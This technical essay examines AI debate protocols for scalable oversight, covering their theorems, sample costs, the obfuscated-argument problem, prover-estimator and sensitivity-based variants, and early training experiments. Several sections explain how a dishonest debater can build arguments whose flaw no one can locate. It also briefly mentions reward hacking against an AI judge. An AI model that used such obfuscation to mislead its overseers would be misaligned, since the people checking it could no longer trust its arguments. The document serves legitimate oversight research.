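The proof sets $d$ to $150K$, rounded up, and the protocol tolerates errors of less than $1/d$ in Alice's probabilities. If all her errors are that small, an honest Alice might have produced the same transcript with a slightly different oracle. The Lipschitz condition then implies that the final probability is off by less than $K/d$, which is at most 1/150.

The thresholds leave a gap so that sampling errors don't determine the outcome of the debate. An honest Bob stops if his own estimate differs from Alice's by at least $1/(2d)$. The judge rules against Alice at half that distance, $1/(4d)$. If Alice is off by $3/(4d)$ or more, Bob almost certainly stops and the judge almost certainly agrees with him. If she is off by less than $3/(8d)$, Bob almost certainly continues, and the lie is too small to matter. Between these two bounds, Bob may stop or continue,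 and both are safe.

When $K$ doubles, the judge has to detect errors half as large. Estimating a proportion twice as precisely takes four times as many answers, so the number of queries grows as $K^2$. Without debaters, the judge could carry out the computation with at most $T$ queries. For long computations, debate therefore saves human labor only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For parity, where $K$ is about $T$, debate would take on the order of $T^2$ queries.

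### A constant can be 20 million

If $K$ stays the same as $T$ grows, the number of queries is constant. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues printed, the judge takes $192 d^2 \log 100$ samples after Bob stops the debate. For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150. With natural logarithms, which the proof's bound on sampling error requires, the number of samples is

$$192 \times 150^2 \times 4.605 \approx 19{,}900{,}000$$

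The judge needs this many because the tolerance is 1/600, so it has to tell 75 percent from about 75.17 percent.

| $K$ | $d$ | Judge's tolerance, in percentage points | Answers if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 300 | 0.08 | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0.0017 | 199 billion |

Each rater still sees only one passage of the contract, but 20 million raters have to answer the same question about that passage. If the contract has 10,000 passages, having someone judge each passage once would take far less labor. At these constants, debate saves human labor in a contested case only if the computation requires more than 20 million judgments. The average amount of labor could be lower, since the judge asks nobody unless Bob stops the debate.

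The proof's constants are not optimized. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, reduces the number of answers required from 20 million to about 3.3 million. Allowing the final probability to be off by 1/20 instead of 1/150 reduces it further to about 59,000, and the honest side still wins at least 57 percent of the time. That is still a lot of answers for one training example.

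Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls it "a fairly simple theorem" and gives the code for the protocol, which takes its random draws from outside instead of from copies of the debaters. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in Lean's package index, this version proves correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. It also makes the theorem slightly stronger by defining the Lipschitz condition a little differently. Its constants differ from the printed ones, so the figure of 20 million applies to the printed protocol. The paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants if they are unsure.

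In both versions, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. This bound is low partly because the underlying computation only has to be right more than two times in three. Irving explains that the exact value doesn't matter as long as it exceeds one half, since repeating the debate can raise it. With about 130 repetitions, the honest side wins the majority verdict with 99 percent probability, though each repetition may require its own 20 million answers. Training doesn't need the repetitions, because the honest debater already has the higher expected reward in a single debate.

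### What the debaters write and the raters see

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate Theorem 6.2 with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
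3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

The plan is the computation. Alice carries it out and records everything that shows she followed it, such as the passages that explain why she kept or dropped each study. Bob checks every step. The steps that decide whether a study has a clear flaw require judgment, so they query the oracle.

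Suppose Alice excludes a study, stating that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it, and Bob stops the debate there. The raters then decide only whether this study has the flaw Alice describes. They don't need to consider the other studies, the statistics, or whether caffeine improves learning. Alice wins the whole debate if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. She loses if it is 60 percent. She also loses if it is 90 percent, even though more people then agree with her about the study, because the protocol tests the accuracy of her stated probability.

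With the printed constants and $K = 1$, if the true figure is 75 percent, "close enough" means between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. An honest Alice who predicts 76 percent would almost certainly lose. To be accurate enough, the honest debaters sample their own predictions of what people would say $192 d^2 \log(100T)$ times at each step, or about 80 million times per step when there are a million steps. A model that can state the probability directly doesn't need the samples, but its number has to be just as accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much ability in AI systems, and they leave open whether an approximately correct prediction of human judgment would be enough.

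$K$ depends on how stable the meta-analysis is. If the conclusion depends on a single doubtful study, $K$ is only about 1. If the conclusion behaves like a close vote among a hundred doubtful decisions to keep or drop a study, $K$ is about 8, and the judge needs 64 times as many answers.

### When Alice supplies the plan

If the researcher has no plan to give, they can ask Alice whether caffeine improves learning and require her to propose a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification together are a witness. The computation then consists of two fixed instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan. Bob can now stop the debate to dispute the plan itself, for example Alice's decision to count only exam results.

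Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 show that the judge still makes a constant number of queries if people always give the same answer, and on the order of $K^2$ if they don't. Debate now covers the questions in NP, with human judgment as the oracle, and those in MA, a version of NP in which the check may use randomness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these arguably the most important questions for safety, because they include the case in which an AI proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work.

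However, these theorems assume that the honest Alice is given the plan that serves as the witness. Her time limit covers defending the plan but not finding it, which could take far longer. If she had to find a plan herself and couldn't, she would have none to defend, even if the right answer were yes.

A dishonest Alice has unlimited time to search for a wrong plan in which people would approve every step. The theorems exclude such plans by assumption, since they define the right answer as the one that a full human check would support. If people share a blind spot, Bob can see that the plan is bad but have no step to show them that they would reject. A random oracle doesn't solve this, because the randomness models disagreement between people, and here they agree on the wrong answer. The paper also leaves open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that answers some queries incorrectly.

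### The price of an efficient honest debater

All of these theorems require an argument short enough to write out in full, and a person must be able to check every step. Bob can find Alice's mistake in polynomial time only because he can go through the whole argument himself. Unlike debaters with unlimited computation, Alice and Bob can't argue about a computation of $2^{100}$ steps that nobody ever writes down.

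A contract or a meta-analysis may meet both conditions, but a judgment that a model has learned from data may meet neither. Suppose a neural network predicts that a molecule is toxic, and nobody can say why. The prediction takes polynomial time, and the judge could check any multiplication inside the network, but this would confirm only that the network made the prediction. To support the claim that the molecule is toxic, Alice needs reasons a chemist could follow, and there may not be any short enough to write down. Irving expects later theorems to need additional oracles to represent heuristics that machines have and people don't.

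In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) ask whether the honest debater can be efficient without anyone having to write out an argument that people could check in full, and they propose a protocol for such cases. Staying efficient is difficult because a dishonest debater may need only polynomial time to produce an argument that the honest one would need exponential time to refute.

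## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A debater can be certain that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. Testing whether a number is prime gives an example. If 391 were prime, dividing $2^{390}$ by 391 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 285, so 391 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 17 and 23. The Miller-Rabin test, a refinement of this check, can quickly identify non-prime numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring them.

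Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this gap to show how debate by repeated division fails when the debaters have limited computing time. Let $x$ be the product of two large random primes. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says of each that it contains no factor of $x$. Bob runs the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But he has to choose one interval to dispute, and Alice then divides it further. As in the debate over the primes below 16, a single wrong choice loses him the debate.

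For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, Bob would have to choose the correct half about a thousand times in a row. If he could do that reliably, he could factor the number. Alice's argument is obfuscated because she can't factor the number either, and doesn't need to, since she only names the endpoints of intervals.

If Bob had unlimited computation, he would find the factors. In doubly efficient debate, Alice could not make the argument at all, because she would have to write out a check of every number. But requiring her to write out every step also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI uses but impossibly long when expanded into steps a person can judge. In recursive debate, which was meant for this case, the debaters would use the short form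 as a guide and expand only one path through the long one.

### Physics debates between people

The problem first appeared in practice in debates between people. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests of the debate game with human debaters and judges, using physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To select judges who could think clearly but found the physics hard, they recruited people online and accepted only those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

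At first, dishonest debaters also dodged questions, or made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To stop this, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round, and used cross-examination to hold them to what they had said. Obfuscated arguments still worked under the new rules. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

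A debater can follow the recipe without knowing where the flaw will end up. They pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that their answer follows from it, then defend each of these two claims in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Alice defends a false statement $F$. She picks an unrelated statement $A$ that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but she doesn't know which. To defend "$A$", she picks another such statement $B$, and claims "if $B$, then $A$" and "if that conditional is true, then $A$". She defends "if $A$, then $F$" the same way, using a third statement $C$. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 25 percent chance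 of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1 percent chance of being false, so Bob can truthfully say of any claim only that it is very probably true.

Forbidding long arguments in which every step has to hold would also rule out honest arguments, which can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano drew honest argument trees for two of their physics questions. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already around 30 claims. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides disagreed at most over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96 percent likely. To favor the honest side there, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which is hard for a judge who doesn't know the physics.

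The judge therefore sees the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a complicated argument and says a flaw is unlikely, while the other says there must be a flaw somewhere but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is almost certain to be correct, as it would be in an honest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool anyone in practice. The honest debater proves that the number is composite by proving that the Miller-Rabin test works, and mathematicians can explain why a mistake in that proof would be easier to find than a factor. Failing to find a mistake is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In the physics debates, the honest debater might only be able to say that a certain approach to a problem tends to get messy. The debater learned this by solving many problems, and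 a judge who hasn't solved them has no reason to believe it.

This evidence is a set of worked examples, not win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that nobody had tested this systematically. The examples do show that skilled people can write such arguments about ordinary physics, without any cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through it would turn up a flaw. Such a search would work if the argument is small, or if its conclusion could be wrong only when the argument has many flaws. They expected many important decisions to have no argument of either kind.

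### Letting Bob be unsure

In the debates so far, Bob loses because the rules require him to say where the flaw is. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims and chooses which one to examine next. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice earns her reward by showing that his probabilities are wrong.

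Let $d$ be the number of times the debate divides a claim, and $r$ a number below 1 that sets the stakes. In the version corrected in July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with this probability produces a yes or a no, and if it matches Alice's answer, she receives $r^{d+1}$.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
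3. She divides the claim into $q$ subclaims.
4. Bob states a probability for each subclaim in turn. After each one, a random draw marks the subclaim true or false, and Bob can take the earlier draws into account.
5. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the drawn answers into an answer for the current claim. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is the difference times $r^k$, where $k$ is the number of divisions left, counting this one.
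6. Alice picks a subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. When no divisions are left, the judge decides the current claim from evidence that a fresh copy of Alice supplies without seeing the rest of the debate. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, at full weight.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Because $r$ is below 1, the stakes rise toward the bottom of the debate, where a person checks the answer.

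Suppose Alice claims again that $x$ is prime, and names ten intervals, any of which might contain the smaller factor. Bob gives "$x$ is prime" a probability of zero. He gives each "no factor here" a probability of 90 percent and arranges the draws so that exactly one of the ten comes out false. The combined answer is then always "not prime", which matches his probability of zero. Alice can pick an interval and say that 90 percent is too low. If the judge settled that interval directly, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Her average gain would also be zero if she said "too high". She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

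*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be confident that the function has bugs without finding one, and its author probably doesn't know where they are either. Under the new rules, the reviewer can give the function a low probability of working, and the author has to supply enough tests to make that estimate look unreasonable.

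But Bob could do the same to an honest argument, saying that something in it is wrong and putting a small amount of doubt on every step. Whether Alice can get him penalized for this depends on how much small doubts can damage the argument.

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and both sides accept that it does if more than half of 12 studies support it. Eight do, so two of those would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Bob wants the answer to be no, so he gives the claim that the drug works a probability of zero. To keep his probabilities consistent, he sorts the eight supporting studies into four pairs and says that one pair, chosen at random, is false. In his account, each of the eight has a 75 percent chance of being true, but there is never a majority. Alice picks any of the eight and says that 75 percent is too low, and the judge confirms the study. She gains one quarter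 on average.

With $r = 1/4$ and one division, Alice's initial reward is 1/16. By lying, Bob avoids losing that amount but loses 1/4, four times as much. If he instead tells the truth about the studies, the majority is true, which contradicts his answer of zero for the drug, and he loses 1/4 in that round.

### What stability means after the correction

The number 4 in this example is the stability $\rho$ of the argument. In the corrected definition, a decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, for any probabilities that Bob could assign,

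$$P[\text{combined answer is wrong}] \le \rho \cdot \max_i P[\text{answer to subclaim } i \text{ is wrong}]$$

The protocol sets $r$ to $1/\rho$. An error in Bob's answers can grow by at most a factor of $\rho$ from one level to the next, and the stakes grow by the same factor with each level down. Whenever Bob answers truthfully again, or the judge imposes the true answer, Bob has lost at least $\rho$ times as much from his lie as he gained from it.

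The original 2025 definition also limited how far Bob's errors could spread, but it required each probability to be nearly right whatever the earlier draws were. The trick with the pairs violates this requirement, because once the first study in a pair comes out false, Bob calls the second false with certainty. The corrected definition limits only the overall chance that each answer is wrong, so it allows Bob's errors to occur together.

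The two definitions give the majority vote about the drug very different stability. Suppose Bob may be wrong about each of the eight supporting studies 1 percent of the time. If his errors are independent, at least two of the studies come out false only 0.27 percent of the time, so the conclusion is wrong less often than his judgment of any single study. If his errors come in pairs, the conclusion is wrong 4 percent of the time.

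In the original version, $\rho$ had to be below 1, which meant that errors had to shrink at every level. The corrected definition makes this impossible for any decomposition whose conclusion depends on the subclaims. Bob can get a set of answers wrong all at once, which makes the conclusion wrong as often as each answer is. So $\rho$ is at least 1, and errors normally grow. The honest prover's guaranteed reward changes from nearly $1/n$ for questions of length $n$ in the original theorem to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in the corrected one, which falls with every level of the debate.

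### What Theorem 6.1 requires

Theorem 6.1 guarantees Alice this reward if the decomposition is $\rho$-stable and a single model can answer the original question and every subclaim that can come up in the decomposition, including the evidence at the bottom. An honest Alice with that ability then earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, however much computation he has. If each of these two conditions holds for 99 percent of the questions, the guarantee covers at least 98 percent of them.

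The second condition excludes an expert who is sure of the conclusion from experience but would have to guess at the subclaims. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest side was often in roughly this position.

For the estimator, the theorem states that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward down to

$$\frac{P[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

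where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation. An Alice who is right about 70 percent of the questions earns at most 70 percent of the full reward, plus the margin. This part does not depend on stability. As Brown-Cohen and Irving put it, stability is required for usefulness and not for safety: if Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol may fail to reward her for telling the truth, but it still doesn't reward her for lying.

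The proof gives Bob a circuit whose size is at most proportional to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

and each gate may run Alice once. This is "comparable" to Alice's computation in the sense that it is a polynomial multiple of it when $q$ is fixed. The factor $2^{3q}$ appears because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. For 12 studies, it is about 69 billion. For 99 studies, it has 90 digits.

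The margin also makes the bound much larger, since it must be smaller than the reward it protects. If Bob keeps $\eta$ at a tenth of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, each extra level multiplies the bound by about $\rho^2$, which is 16 when $\rho$ is 4, and multiplies the number of claims at the bottom by $q$. The bound can therefore be lower than the work of an exhaustive search only if Alice divides each claim into more than 16 subclaims, at which point $2^{3q}$ exceeds $10^{15}$. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need far less, but they give little reason to expect savings on arguments of a practical size.

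The proof also doesn't provide a way to find Bob. It constructs him by online gradient descent, correcting his probabilities whenever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Every correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the procedure cannot be run. The proof shows that a small enough circuit for Bob exists, but training would have to find it by other means.

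That circuit is also tailored to one particular Alice. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so Alice can still get away with lies on some of them.

A reader asked Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two need access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would have, a condition that the paper leaves mostly implicit. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. Doubly efficient debate, by contrast, works even when the dishonest debater is far stronger.

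### Majority votes and chains of steps

In the debate over the 12 drug studies, $\rho$ is 4 because eight of them support the drug. A larger majority makes $\rho$ smaller. If seven of the 12 studies support the drug, one wrong study changes the conclusion, so Bob can pick one of the seven at random to call false, and $\rho$ is 7. If all 12 support it, six have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and $\rho$ is 2.

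A claim that needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true is as fragile as possible, with $\rho = q$. If all the subclaims are true, Bob can call exactly one false, chosen at random. He is then wrong about each subclaim with probability only $1/q$, but his conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is at least $q$. And $\rho$ can't exceed $q$, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the $q$ separate chances.

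Halving a computation is a decomposition of this kind. A record of 1,024 steps is correct only if both halves are correct, so $q = 2$ and $\rho = 2$. It takes ten halvings to get down to a single step. By calculation from the definition, the reward that Theorem 6.1 guarantees an honest Alice is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} = \frac{1}{2^{11}} = \frac{1}{2{,}048}$$

on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Dividing the record into more parts at once makes this worse. With $T$ steps and $q$ parts at each level, $q^d = T$, so the reward is $1/(qT)$, which is largest when $q$ is 2.

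The table applies the same calculation to several decompositions. In the rows with studies, each study's verdict depends on 12 further claims, and so on for three levels.

| Decomposition | $\rho$ | Levels | Claims at the bottom | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 steps at once | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Halving 1,024 steps | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1/2,048 |
| Majority of 12, at least 7 in favor | 7 | 3 | 1,728 | 1/2,401 |
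| Majority of 12, at least 8 in favor | 4 | 3 | 1,728 | 1/256 |

A clear majority at each level covers more claims than the halved computation and still earns Alice eight times as much. In the halving case, if a single step is false, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it at random, so the protocol's guarantee is no better than that of spot checks. Mathematical proofs, programs and long calculations are mostly chains of this kind.

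Barnes raised this objection when the original paper came out, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows these arguments but gives them almost no reward, so little changes in practice. Barnes also wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She had asked then how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones with the same structure, and the protocol instead keeps both from winning.

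Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest finding more evidence. If several independent pieces of evidence support each judgment in a chain, a majority vote can replace the single judgment, and one mistake no longer makes the whole argument fail. The construction goes back to von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. Five studies that rely on the same faulty dataset make a stable argument for a false conclusion. Stability itself matters only for usefulness, but obtaining it this way also raises a safety problem, so someone has to judge whether the sources could share a mistake.

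Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in 2020 used the wrong tactics and could have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence, but nobody has tested this.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove Bob's probabilities in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Alice states an answer for each subclaim. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning its $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, and if he is right she loses. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random and the debate continues with it. The judge checks whatever is left at the end.

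In one example, an AI agent writes a social science paper and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. The assumption counts as justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one by picking a paper at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive to a single paper.

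The probabilities that Bob should use for his draw come from a quantity in complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to equal $\rho$. To calculate it, list every set of subclaims whose reversal would flip the conclusion. Then give these sets weights so that no subclaim carries a total of more than 1, and make the sum of all the weights as large as possible. For the drug with eight favorable studies out of 12, four separate pairs get a weight of 1 each, and the sum is 4. (Li and colleagues note that the robustness some single-prover proofs require is a special case of a bound on this quantity.)

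Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, and so with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ over a debate with $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$, three levels and 99 papers at each, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. After 191 debates, the chance that at least one has exposed it is above 95 percent.

This protocol doesn't need an estimator fitted to a particular opponent. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect the protocol to be easier to train for, but they haven't trained any models with it.

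But it handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate and has the same difficulty with chains. Bob's chance of drawing the false step among the 1,024 is $1/2^{10}$, the same as if he had picked one at random from the whole record. Li and colleagues prove that this can't be improved in their model. If the best available decomposition has sensitivity $\rho$ at each level, any protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flawed subclaim with constant probability. This comes close to proving Barnes and Christiano's informal conclusion from 2020 that only small or robust arguments can be trusted.

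The theorem assumes that human judgment is a black box, which answers queries but has no structure a protocol could exploit. All the earlier theorems about debate made the same assumption, and Li and colleagues argue that further progress requires dropping it. Barnes had suggested a possible direction. Debaters who examine the proof that Miller-Rabin works have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they lack such concepts for the intervals. A protocol that could detect this difference would allow judges to trust some long, fragile arguments, but nobody has designed one.

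### Training models on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The prover and the estimator started as copies of the same Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in most runs and 3 or 8 billion in others. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

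Training followed the schedule recommended in the theory, with the estimator updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The 1-billion-parameter model trained for up to 100 iterations, or about 20 prover updates.

The models Guan and Hou trained hardly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its outputs had moved, remained almost flat. The original model would probably have done about as well as the trained prover. The larger models showed the same pattern, with rewards near zero. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

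A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain the failure. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn, or their claim that this failure is structural and not a matter of scale. They list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes, and their runs with larger models were too short to rule these out. Theorem 6.1 also assumes a prover that can answer every subclaim and divide claims sensibly. The prover in the experiment could do neither, and training had barely changed it, so its behavior is weak evidence of what the incentives would produce.

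The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained Bob, the estimator, directly on the correct answers to the subclaims, penalizing the squared difference between his probability and the truth. In the theorem's protocol, Bob has no such answers and only receives the opposite of Alice's reward. The change should have made his job easier, but he still didn't improve. This suggests that estimating probabilities for loosely worded claims about a long text is hard for models of this size, whatever game they are trained in.

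None of this tests obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debate trees shallow to save computation, and they acknowledge that this excluded the deep trees in which obfuscated arguments arise. They didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any. The stand-in judges could probably have answered most of the reading questions themselves, so a dishonest prover had little opportunity to hide a flaw from them.

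Other work from 2026 shows that training with debate can improve models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained on mathematics with rewards from an AI judge became more accurate when they had to debate. Without debate, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports gains for stronger debaters on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and names tasks that are harder to verify as the next step. Both papers use tasks whose answers researchers can check, which makes accuracy easy to measure but doesn't show what happens when neither debater can find the flaw.

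Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and he hoped to see datasets built to probe it. Barnes would prefer to run fewer debates, with well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed a task in which debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses another particular theorem. The debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would then have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

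## When one AI can replace two

The protocols described so far rely on a second AI to expose the first one's mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi ask whether the judge can do without the second AI. They doubt that the conditions for debate will be met. The two models must have an incentive to argue against each other and be equally able to do so, and one of them must be truthful.

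Debate depends less on the two AIs being equally able than on one of them being truthful. Doubly efficient debate works even when the liar is far stronger than the honest debater. The theorems guarantee that an honest debater does well against a dishonest one, but they don't cover two dishonest debaters. If Alice makes a false claim and Bob lets it pass, the judge accepts it.

An interactive proof needs only one AI, the prover, so the judge must catch false claims without an honest opponent's help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure. But a consultant can win by being persuasive, whereas the judge in an interactive proof accepts a claim only after checks that have a known chance of exposing a lie.

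### Relativization

For purely mathematical questions, one prover can do as much as two debaters. A single untrusted prover with unlimited computation can prove the "yes" answers to some questions by exchanging messages with a polynomial-time judge. These questions form the class IP. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, the same class that debate can decide with such a judge.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "$x$ and $y$" becomes the product $xy$, and "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. The formulas also work for other numbers, so if $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 5, "$x$ and $y$" is 15. Alice makes claims about these polynomials, and the judge tests her claims at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost certainly fails the test. The judge therefore needs no opponent to point out where the error is.

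This method fails when a step of the computation requires a person's judgment. For example, a person can judge whether a clause is fair to the tenant, but nobody can do so once the bits that spell out the clause are replaced with numbers like 3 and 5.

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes because, if the halving protocol ends at a question to the oracle, the judge can ask it. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, because for an oracle with random but fixed answers, there are almost certainly questions that debate can decide but a single prover can't prove. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that MIP = NEXP, the corresponding theorem for several provers who can't communicate with each other, doesn't relativize either.

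### One changed answer in 10,000

A different single-prover method might still have worked for human judgments. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no single-prover method works for all computations that consult a random oracle. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) For every running time $t$, there is a computation of about $t$ steps that a judge can't verify with $o(t)$ queries, a number that becomes a negligible fraction of $t$ as $t$ grows. This holds however many messages Alice and the judge exchange, and even if the judge only has to resist liars with limited computing time.

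Barbara and colleagues use a computation based on parity. Suppose it takes the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd, and the judge can ask only 1,000 of them. A dishonest Alice picks one of the 10,000 at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the true one. She otherwise does what an honest prover would do if the changed answer were real. The judge can notice a difference only by asking that question, which happens at most 10 percent of the time. If honest proofs always convince the judge, her false one succeeds at least 90 percent of the time.

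With a second debater, the judge needs only one question, because an honest Bob can point to the changed answer.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) turns any debate into a single-prover protocol by combining Bob and the judge into one larger judge, who runs Bob's program and questions Alice. The paper uses this construction to prove a result about privacy, but it also helps explain what Bob contributes. The impossibility result for parity applies to the larger judge, so Bob and the judge together must make a number of queries proportional to $t$. In a debate, the judge trusts Bob to be honest, so Bob can make nearly all of these queries by predicting what people would say, and people have to answer only one.

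### Spot checks

Parity is the worst case, since any wrong answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering computations that tolerate some wrong answers. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if, on every input, the output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Changing an early answer may change which questions come later, but only the answers altered directly count toward this fraction.

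Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgments and is robust to errors in 1 percent of them. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than 100 of her answers must be wrong. Each random check then has at least a 1 percent chance of finding a wrong one, and the chance that 459 checks all miss is at most

$$0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$$

If 1 percent of 10,000 answers are wrong, a judge who checks 459 at random finds an error with 99 percent probability. The number of checks depends on the fraction of wrong answers, not the total, so 459 would also be enough for a million answers. But if the computation tolerates errors in only 0.1 percent of the answers, the judge needs about 4,600 checks. If one wrong answer can change the result, the judge has to check 9,900 of the 10,000 for the same probability.

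In the same setting, where people always give the same answer, doubly efficient debate needs at most one question. It needed the 20 million answers to handle random disagreement between people, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their model, so that figure can't be compared with the 459.

### What the protocol adds to spot checks

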